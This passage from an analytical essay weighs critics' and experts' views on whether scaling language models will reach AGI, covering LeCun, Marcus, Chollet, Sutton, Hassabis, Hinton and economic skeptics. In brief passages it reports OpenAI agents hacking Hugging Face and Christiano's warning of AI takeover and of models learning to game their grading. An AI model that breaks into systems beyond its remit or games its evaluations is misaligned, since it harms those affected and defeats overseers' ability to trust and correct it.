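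Those are good results for so little robot data, but housework is much harder than moving a cup. LeCun's own start-up, AMI Labs, may not be relying on world models alone. Its researcher Quentin Garrido proposed in October to combine them with vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements quickly, according to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*. Garrido cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70 per cent of tasks. Developers usually build vision-language-action models on top of a language model, so a robot that used this combination might draw on both language models and world models.

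The best reply to LeCun is that a network may have to form a world model to predict tokens well. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity with an error rate below 2 per cent, although the training data never showed the board. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

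More recently, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described how OpenAI's model handled unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra recorded each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. With access to a code interpreter, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. That is close to what LeCun says a system must do. Text was clearly a rich enough source for this ability, although OpenAI's models also train on images and on practice at tasks.

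LeCun can fairly answer that such games are small, orderly worlds. ARC Prize itself notes that their rules are deterministic and that they lack the complexity of the real world. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he now grants that language models capture knowledge from images and video as well as text, but says they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. The claim that next-token training cannot produce any world model is probably wrong, but it is still unclear whether such training can produce one good enough for working in a kitchen. LeCun's alternative has not reached that standard either.

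### Do errors compound?

LeCun has also given a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. In a 2023 lecture he let e stand for the chance that any one token takes an answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If the chance is the same at every step, and no later token can repair the damage, the probability that an answer of n steps is still acceptable is:

P = (1 − e)^n

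If a system has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 0.004 per cent. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the system cannot correct them.

How many tasks a model completes depends on whether its errors are independent, as well as on its average error rate. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten but gets 10 per cent of steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but it completes 90 per cent of the tasks because all its errors fall in the hard ones. Real errors do tend to cluster in hard problems and at a few difficult steps. Clustering also makes retrying less useful than it would be if errors were random, because a model may misread a problem the same way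 on every attempt.

If a model immediately notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It then gets through 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time. This kind of correction postpones the decline but doesn't stop it.

The decline stops if the model can repair its earlier mistakes. If, at each step, an attempt that is on track has a chance e of going wrong and one that has gone wrong has a chance r of recovering, the share on track eventually settles at r/(r + e), the point where as many attempts recover at each step as go wrong. With e at 1 per cent and r at 20 per cent, that share is about 95 per cent, however long the task.

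| Assumption, with an average error rate of 1 per cent | Success at 100 steps | Success at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 37% | 0.004% |
| All errors fall in a tenth of the tasks | 90% | 90% |
| The model fixes nine errors in ten at once | 90% | 37% |
| The model has a 20% chance per step of repairing a past error | 95% | 95% |

Success therefore depends mostly on whether a system can notice its mistakes while it can still fix them. Tests and proof checkers make that easy in programming and mathematics, but a system can't take back an email once the recipient has read it. The calculation is thus a reason to expect language models to be strong in mathematics and coding and weaker elsewhere, which is roughly the pattern LeCun himself describes. It isn't a reason to expect them to fail at long tasks in general.

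Some evidence supports LeCun's claim that a model's chance of success falls exponentially with length. In 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord analysed METR's tests of software tasks and found that the results fitted a simple model fairly well, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. That chance differs between AI models. Halving it doubles an agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, so METR's finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months means that the failure rate halved at the same pace. LeCun said in 2023 that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. Developers have greatly reduced it by giving models tools and training them to check their work, though whether that counts as a major redesign depends partly on how the term is defined.

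LeCun's own remarks about AI agents are hard to reconcile with the pessimistic version of the argument about compounding errors. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed safeguards and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", meaning that they had no will of their own (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). But such a break-in takes many steps that depend on one another, and a system whose errors compounded without correction would be unlikely to manage it.

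World models have the same weakness, because each step a JEPA predicts becomes the starting point for the next prediction. The V-JEPA 2 team reported that accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead. To limit this, their robots carried out one action, looked at the scene again and made a new plan. A language-model agent does much the same when it runs its code and reads the error message.

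### Marcus: networks generalise poorly

Marcus has made a version of his argument since the 1990s:

1. Neural networks are reliable on cases that resemble their training data and unreliable on cases that do not.
2. No amount of training data will cover every case that a general intelligence has to deal with.
3. Symbolic systems, such as equations and computer programs, apply a rule to any value of a variable, familiar or not.
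4. Therefore, AGI needs symbolic components as well as networks, and scaling the networks will not replace them.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus describes neural networks and symbolic systems as complementary, since networks learn well but generalise weakly, while symbolic systems generalise well but hardly learn. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI.

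In a small 1998 experiment, Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. The networks then copied new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. Because the last digit was always 0 during training, the connections leading from the last input never changed, and the networks learned to output 0 in that position regardless of the input. A person would probably guess that the rule was to copy. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that language models similarly approximate the function of how people use language, and that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

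That experiment applies less directly to current models. The 1998 networks had separate connections for each position in the number, so nothing they learned about one digit carried over to another. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses the same parameters at every position in a text. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that transformers learn internal mechanisms that copy patterns, even in random sequences of tokens that were not in the training data. This shows that a network can learn at least some rules that apply to any value, so Marcus needs evidence that modern networks still fail on unfamiliar cases.

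One of the most widely cited pieces of evidence is *GSM-Symbolic*, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and tested about 25 models on 50 versions of each question. In some tests they added conditions that made the questions harder, and in others they added a remark that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picked 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

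| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models were probably matching patterns and not reasoning formally. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this, because the three models in the table lost only 0.3 to 2.2 points, although one small model outside the table lost nine. The Apple team also stressed that scores varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 points for one model. Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance would produce much of this variation. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its scores on 100-question tests have a standard deviation of four points, and the best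 and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points.

The results with irrelevant remarks are better evidence, because a drop of 32 points is far too large to be chance. But the study did not test people, who also assume that a teacher mentions a number for a reason. In a French experiment from around 1980, most of the primary-school pupils who were told that a boat carried 26 sheep and 10 goats used those numbers to work out the captain's age. The drop was also only about half as large for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, as for GPT-4o. The weakness was real in 2024, but broad scaling was already reducing it.

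A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy collapsed at around ten discs, when the solution takes 1,023 moves. Marcus thought this was devastating for language models. Critics pointed out that some of the longer puzzles of another type had no solution, and that writing out every move could exceed the models' output limit. When critics asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. This result supports both sides, because the models could evidently work out the rule but could apply it reliably only by having a symbolic system run it.

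Marcus sees the industry's use of such tools as support for his view. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is better because it is neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with explicit rules, and not because of scaling. He cites a file in its leaked source code whose 3,167 lines contain 486 branching points, where conventional if-then rules decide what happens next. This doesn't establish his claim, because almost all software contains if-then rules, and separating the two causes would require running old and new models inside the same program. Nicky Case and Nora Danger offer a better-controlled comparison. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes their solver for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, which uses no neural network. It solved 13 per cent of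 the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best purely neural entry to the ARC contest, it scored 31.5 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, and they say the combination beat either method alone. However, they used cheap hardware and small models, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

The strongest reply to Marcus is that networks can learn to create and use symbols without engineers building them in. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product was using symbolic world models. He was right that such models are useful, but Astra invented its own notation for the puzzle games and wrote the rules itself, which counts against the idea that scaled networks cannot develop symbolic models. Company leaders also already count tools and code as part of the present approach,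 so they can accept most of his conclusion and still expect broad scaling to lead to AGI.

Marcus's narrower claim, which is harder to answer, is that the gains will stay concentrated in areas where a machine can check the result. After Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but credited much of it to Alpöge's guidance over several months. He also credited Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Alpöge's role is a good reason to doubt that the system could have worked alone, but not much of a reason to doubt that it can generalise, since no training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

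### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

Chollet's objection concerns what test scores can show. He made it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before language models had attracted much public attention:

1. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills.
2. Developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any given task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge.
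3. Therefore, a high score is evidence of intelligence only in relation to the knowledge and practice that went into it.

Chess programs beat every human player but cannot do anything else, and researchers learned little about general intelligence from their success. If scaling raises language models' test scores mainly by adding training data that resembles the tests, researchers may learn equally little from those scores.

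Chollet put his definition into a formula. Leaving out some of the weighting, it is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution a system could not have worked out from its training examples alone.
- P is priors, the relevant knowledge that the system had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant information that it received while learning.

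In simplified form, Chollet's measure of intelligence divides generalization difficulty (GD) by the sum of prior knowledge (P) and experience (E). Suppose two systems get equal results on the same test, and both have a P of 0.1. The first had little practice, so its E is 0.1 and its GD is 0.6, which gives it a score of 3. The second practised on nearly every variant of the task, so its E is 0.8 and its GD is only 0.1, which gives it 0.11. By this measure, the first system is 27 times as intelligent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate real ones, because the full definitions depend on the length of the shortest possible program for a task, which no general method can find.

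Chollet therefore designed a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. Chollet kept some of them secret so that developers could not train on them.

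The best reply is that the newest models do well even on a test designed around Chollet's definition. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run these tests, had about 500 members of the public try the third version and recorded how many actions they needed to solve each game. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on nearly every level, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could finish the games. ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

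Counting actions measures how much experience a model needed inside the game, but not how much it had before. Astra had already been trained on far more reading and practice than any person could fit into a lifetime, and Chollet's formula counts all the relevant part of it. Defenders of scaling can reply that people also start with a great deal that they learned in childhood or inherited from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Nobody knows how to compare the two amounts. The earlier training may not matter much in practice, because if a model can learn any new job as quickly as a person, its developers pay for the training once and every later task benefits.

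Chollet's argument is a good reason to interpret test scores carefully, but it doesn't show that scaling can't produce efficient learners. Astra is evidence that it can, at least in games with fixed rules and clear goals.

### Sutton: imitation is not experience

Sutton is an unlikely critic of scaling. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Enthusiasts for scaling cite it constantly. But he thinks language models depend too heavily on human knowledge to be a good example. His argument, as he put it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, is roughly this:

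1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in the world.
2. To get better at achieving goals, a system has to act, see what happens and adjust.
3. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, which involves no goal beyond the prediction and no feedback from the world.
4. After training, its parameters stay fixed, so it does not learn from what happens to it in use.
5. Therefore, scaling up imitation will not produce general intelligence.

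Sutton's complaint about goals fits pretraining well. Pretraining on a false statement makes a model more likely to repeat it, because training compares the model's output with the text, not the facts. The complaint applies much less to reinforcement learning, which company leaders already rely on.

Patel suggested that imitation could be a good starting point for reinforcement learning, and this is probably the best reply. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have one chance in 10^50 of producing a particular ten-token answer, so in practice it would never receive a reward. If a pretrained model succeeds in even 5 per cent of its attempts, a hundred attempts produce about five successes to reinforce.

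Sutton himself has praised a system that combines human data with learning from practice. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, then at Google DeepMind, described AlphaProof, which proves theorems in formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker. They expected data from this kind of experience to outgrow human data. They were arguing for a change of emphasis in training, which is compatible with broad scaling.

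The fixed parameters are a more serious problem. A new employee gets better at a job for years, while a language model begins each conversation with the same parameters as the last. Continuing to train the model may not solve this. For a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues at Alberta trained a standard network on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of object apart. The network gradually lost its ability to learn, and its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The team prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units, so the problem has at least one remedy in small networks.

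Developers usually work around the problem by having an agent keep notes on what it has tried and read them before the next attempt. Astra did this in the ARC games, where it worked out the rules from the results of its own actions. This is learning from experience in the ordinary sense, though it lasts only as long as the notes. Notes work well for facts and explicit rules, but it is less clear that they could replace a skill like a surgeon's, which builds up over thousands of operations and is mostly impossible to write down. Developers can also train later models on records of what earlier ones did, which is slow but does change the parameters. This limitation seems to be the hardest of Sutton's points for the companies to answer, because the usual methods work around it without removing it.

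### What each would count as progress

The four critics are looking for different achievements, few of which language models already do well. LeCun wants a household robot that can do what a ten-year-old does without special training, and a car that learns to drive anywhere after a few hours of practice. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he cited the absence of both as evidence that current systems "don't really deal with the real world". He would have to change his mind about scaling only if such a robot came mainly from a larger language model, and one that came from a JEPA would prove him right.

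Marcus looks for reliable performance on open-ended work. His preferred test is the list of ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. In September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. AI now looks close to succeeding at one of the ten, which is turning written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which sounds stricter. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Sutton, by contrast, told Patel that a system with the mind of a squirrel would be most of the way to human intelligence, because he considers language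 a thin layer on top of what animals already do. He wants an agent that learns from ordinary experience throughout its life.

The skeptics disagree more about what to do instead than about what is wrong with scaling. Marcus wants engineers to combine neural networks with explicit rules and knowledge. He calls this only a starting point in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, but it is close to what Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" advised researchers to avoid. Sutton puts reinforcement learning at the centre, while LeCun has told researchers for years to use as little of it as possible and to plan with a world model instead. Chollet's research company, Ndea, is working on networks that guide a search through possible programs. This neurosymbolic approach is much closer to Marcus's than to that of LeCun, who prefers to represent the world as continuous numbers.

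The four critics can't all be right about what to build. If an agent reached human-level ability through practice alone, Sutton would be proved right, and Marcus would have been wrong to insist on symbolic components. Their disagreement doesn't support the companies' position, because all four could be right about what language models lack even if three are wrong about how to fix it. But their shared conclusion gives a developer very little guidance about where to invest instead of scaling.

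## Researchers and executives who fit neither camp

Some AI executives share the critics' view that language models lack something important, while some of the best-known academics expect extremely capable AI within a few years. Others think AGI is too vague a threshold to matter much.

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three types:

- **Scaling maximalists** expect today's methods, with more computing power, small improvements and help from AI researchers that are themselves AI, to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
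- **Paradigm shift advocates** think that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a good foundation but not enough. Those who want a few targeted innovations expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who want a more radical change expect it in the 2050s or later.
- **Economic skeptics** may accept an early date for AGI, but do not expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

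Sarma and colleagues put Amodei in the first group and LeCun and Marcus in the second. The main weakness of their classification is that each of these groups combines a view about methods with a view about when AGI will arrive. This leaves no natural place for someone like Demis Hassabis, who now thinks, roughly, that AGI needs a breakthrough and is two or three years away.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He is now DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. When the company announced the change, he called AGI "close at hand," according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

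Hassabis defines AGI as having every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked him what was missing, and he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a goal into smaller goals and those into steps. He also wanted systems to behave consistently and to invent their own scientific hypotheses. At Davos a year later, Kahn reports, his list included learning from a few examples and learning continuously. He thought AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs".

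His forecasts have moved around more than his list has:

| Date of statement | Forecast | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years, with a 50% chance "within the decade" | 2031–2036 |
| Published June 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The June figure comes from a Stanford interview published by McDowell (2026). An automatic transcript of it reads "20, 30", which almost certainly means 2030. The October figure comes from a Wall Street Journal profile. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala quotes Hassabis as saying in the profile, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His estimates did move nearer during 2026, but the latest are close to those he gave in January 2025. If "within the decade" meant by 2030, he pushed his estimate back less in January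 2026 than "five to ten years" suggests.

Hassabis still doesn't think present models are enough. In the October interview, he said that AGI, unlike them, would have to think consistently and offer original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He nevertheless predicts an early date because he expects the necessary breakthroughs to come quickly. He told his Stanford audience that the leading laboratories could see what else was needed and were working on it.

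DeepMind's history gives him some reason for confidence. Most people thought protein structure prediction was 10 or 20 years away, he said, because biologists had worked out only about 150,000 structures, which is very little data for machine learning. His team succeeded by combining every technique it knew. But protein folding had a clear objective and known answers to check against, and nobody has a comparable way to score whether a system is learning well over years of work.

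Hassabis also admits he was surprised that a network could learn language so well from the internet without acting in the world. He attributes this to human testers, who live in the physical world and pass a little of what they know about it into the model when they approve or reject its answers. This explanation partly concedes LeCun's point that contact with the world matters, but it suggests that a model can get some of that contact second-hand.

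His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on knowledge from before the end of 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test concerns the invention of a theory, so proving an existing conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis from 1859, would not count towards it. It is an odd measure of human-level ability, because almost every human would fail. The training data would also include some of Einstein's early work on the theory. In 1907 he published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and by 1911 he had used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though he got half the correct amount. A system might also fail simply because too little text survives from before 1912 to train a strong model.

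### Ilya Sutskever

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist during the years when it bet most heavily on scale. He now runs a start-up called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do.

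Sutskever thinks today's models lack the human ability to generalise. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career. He argued that today's models are like the first student, because developers train them on enormous numbers of problems that resemble the tests. That would explain how a model can excel at contests and yet, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

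Sutskever also discussed a way to make reinforcement learning more efficient. A model may work on a problem for hours before it receives a score, and until then it learns nothing from the attempt. A value function estimates partway through how well the attempt is going, so the model can learn earlier, just as a chess player who carelessly loses a queen can learn from the mistake before the game ends. But Sutskever thinks this would only speed up learning that could happen without it. He said he had ideas about the deeper problem of generalisation but would not describe them.

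His argument that research can again matter more than scale rests partly on history. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom, on two graphics chips. By his account, the work that produced the transformer used no more than 64. These examples show that important ideas can come from modest resources, but the list is selective, and both ideas became far more valuable once companies scaled them up.

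Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. That range runs from the forecasts of the group RAND calls scaling maximalists to the earlier forecasts of those it calls paradigm shift advocates. After the interview, he clarified on X that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that something important would still be missing. He therefore agrees with the companies that progress will continue, but not that scaling is sufficient for AGI.

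### Academics who expect powerful AI soon

Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, is more impressed by how today's models learn. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked at Google for a decade, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he cut that estimate to between 5 and 20 years and left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers.

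One of Hinton's main reasons was that digital systems can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of a network can each study different data and then combine the changes to their parameters, so that every copy learns what any of them learned. People have to share knowledge through language, and Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries roughly 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, the equivalent of 160 billion such sentences. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits are not new information. The argument is also a better explanation of why a model might know more than any person than of why it would reason better. But it offers an answer to Sutskever's complaint, since thousands of slow learners can make up for much of their slowness by pooling their experience.

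At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it, as Forbes Australia reported.

Bengio, of the University of Montreal, agrees with Hinton about the danger of AI but once sounded more like the skeptics on deep learning's limits. In 2019 he argued that deep learning was good at fast, intuitive judgements but needed new ingredients for slow, deliberate reasoning. In 2023 he estimated that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. The *International AI Safety Report*, which he chairs, said in February 2026 that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research.

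Bengio thinks that if there is a serious chance of dangerous AI within a few years, governments should prepare for it, even if scaling could well fall short. His view is hard to place in RAND's typology, which sorts people by what they expect to happen, because he is mostly arguing about possibilities.

Paul Christiano, who also spoke at the Hinton Lectures, is not based in a university department and no longer works at an AI company. At OpenAI, he helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback. He then founded a non-profit research centre and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

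Christiano's warning implies that AI could be capable of a takeover by 2029, much sooner than he used to expect. In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 15 per cent chance that AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. Such a system would be far beyond human level, so the two statements aren't directly comparable, but he has clearly become more worried about the near future.

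The warning is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's best-known argument about the pace of change. In 2018 he predicted a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year; at the recent rate of about 3 per cent, it takes about 23 years. A takeover by 2029 would leave almost no time for the four-year doubling. Either Christiano has changed his view, or he thinks AI could take control before it has had much effect on economic output. Sarma and colleagues allow for the second possibility, because a laboratory could make rapid progress internally before it released anything.

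### Is AGI already here?

In July 2026, Andrew Gordon Wilson, a professor of machine learning at New York University, went further than any of them, saying that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. His view falls outside RAND's three types because they all concern a future event.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a detailed case for a similar conclusion in *Nature* in February. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that no single test settles whether a person is intelligent, that people build up evidence from what others say and do, and that machines should be judged the same way. Models can hold conversations that pass for human and perform like experts in many subjects. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, which was told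 to adopt a persona. They picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Chen and his colleagues point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence".

That last point is true, but the difference is justified because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can discuss a novel and solve an equation can almost certainly remember yesterday's meeting and learn a new job, so a short conversation reveals a lot about them. The same conversation reveals less about a model, which can be very good at the first two and poor at the others.

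Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Bengio and Marcus, tried to measure this unevenness in October 2025. They took a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and divided human cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, also now an old model, scored 57 per cent, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. The method is flawed because, if each area counts for a tenth of the total, a system could score 90 per cent without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Most employers would find such a system much less capable than its score suggests.

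### Does the threshold matter?

LeCun doubts the concept of AGI as well as the route to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, questions whether humans are truly general, calls AGI a flawed way to describe the future of AI, and argues that AI should specialise instead. LeCun argues that evolution equipped people for a limited range of problems, and that we seem general to ourselves because we rarely notice the problems we can't handle.

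Hassabis had already rejected this argument in December 2025, when he replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that the brain is general in the sense that it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Both descriptions of the brain are reasonable, because LeCun is talking about what people can learn efficiently and Hassabis about what they could learn with unlimited resources. Employers will care mainly about what can be learned efficiently.

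Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a more practical objection. In "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separated four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using them, and organisations eventually reorganise their work around them. A breakthrough speeds up the first stage but doesn't remove the delays in the others. In a follow-up essay that May, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of capability would bring sudden economic effects.

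Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more when they built new factories with a motor on each machine, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work. Sarma and colleagues put the delay between adoption and higher productivity across manufacturing at two to four decades.

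Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that user counts overstate how fast AI is spreading. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months. But economists who surveyed Americans in August 2024 found that although about 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25 per cent more productive, the gain for the whole economy is between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent.

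Early studies of AI at work gave their view some support, though the tools have improved since:

- **Consultants.** In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks suited the model. On a task that did not suit it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than colleagues without AI.
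- **Danish workers.** Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours up to 2024.
- **Programmers.** In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

The result for programmers has not held up. METR reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the first study took about 18 per cent less time with AI. The estimate was highly uncertain, and many developers had refused to do tasks without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The speedup is still modest compared with what the company leaders expect, but it comes from tools available in late 2025.

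People who expect faster change reply that electricity is the wrong comparison. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adapt to an office's existing habits and help the office adopt it. This reply is strong if AI becomes as flexible as a good new employee, but weaker where regulators, liability or public opposition cause the delay, since these do not disappear when a system becomes more capable.

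In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and several colleagues tested 14 models for reliability, including whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task and whether it can handle small changes in the instructions. Reliability had improved only slightly, even though the models had become much more capable. A company can't safely leave its accounts to an agent that usually gets them right but fails unpredictably.

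RAND's label of "economic skeptic" only partly describes Narayanan and Kapoor, because they also doubt that AGI is a meaningful threshold. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that economic skepticism is separate from views about technology, so someone could be both an economic skeptic and one of the other types. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI automating its own research and advancing extremely fast. The two groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade.

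## The survey in which 76 percent doubted scaling

Journalists usually cite one result from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, to show what the field as a whole thinks. In that survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield cited the result as a sign that most academics in the field agreed with LeCun.

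The survey was part of a larger project in which Rossi and a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote a report on 17 topics in AI research between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Smith (2025) announced the report on 7 March in *Report on the future of AI research*. Rossi also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff prepared and sent out a questionnaire on the same topics. AAAI (2025) counted 475 respondents. Of these, 67 per cent were mainly affiliated with academia and 19 per cent with corporate research, and about 20 per cent were students. Just over half were in North America, and most of the rest were split evenly between Asia and Europe.

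AAAI's introduction to the report doesn't give the number of people invited or the dates when they answered. The response rate is therefore unknown, and the answers could come from any time between summer 2024 and early March 2025.

### What AAAI asked about AGI

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI's summary quotes only five words of the question.

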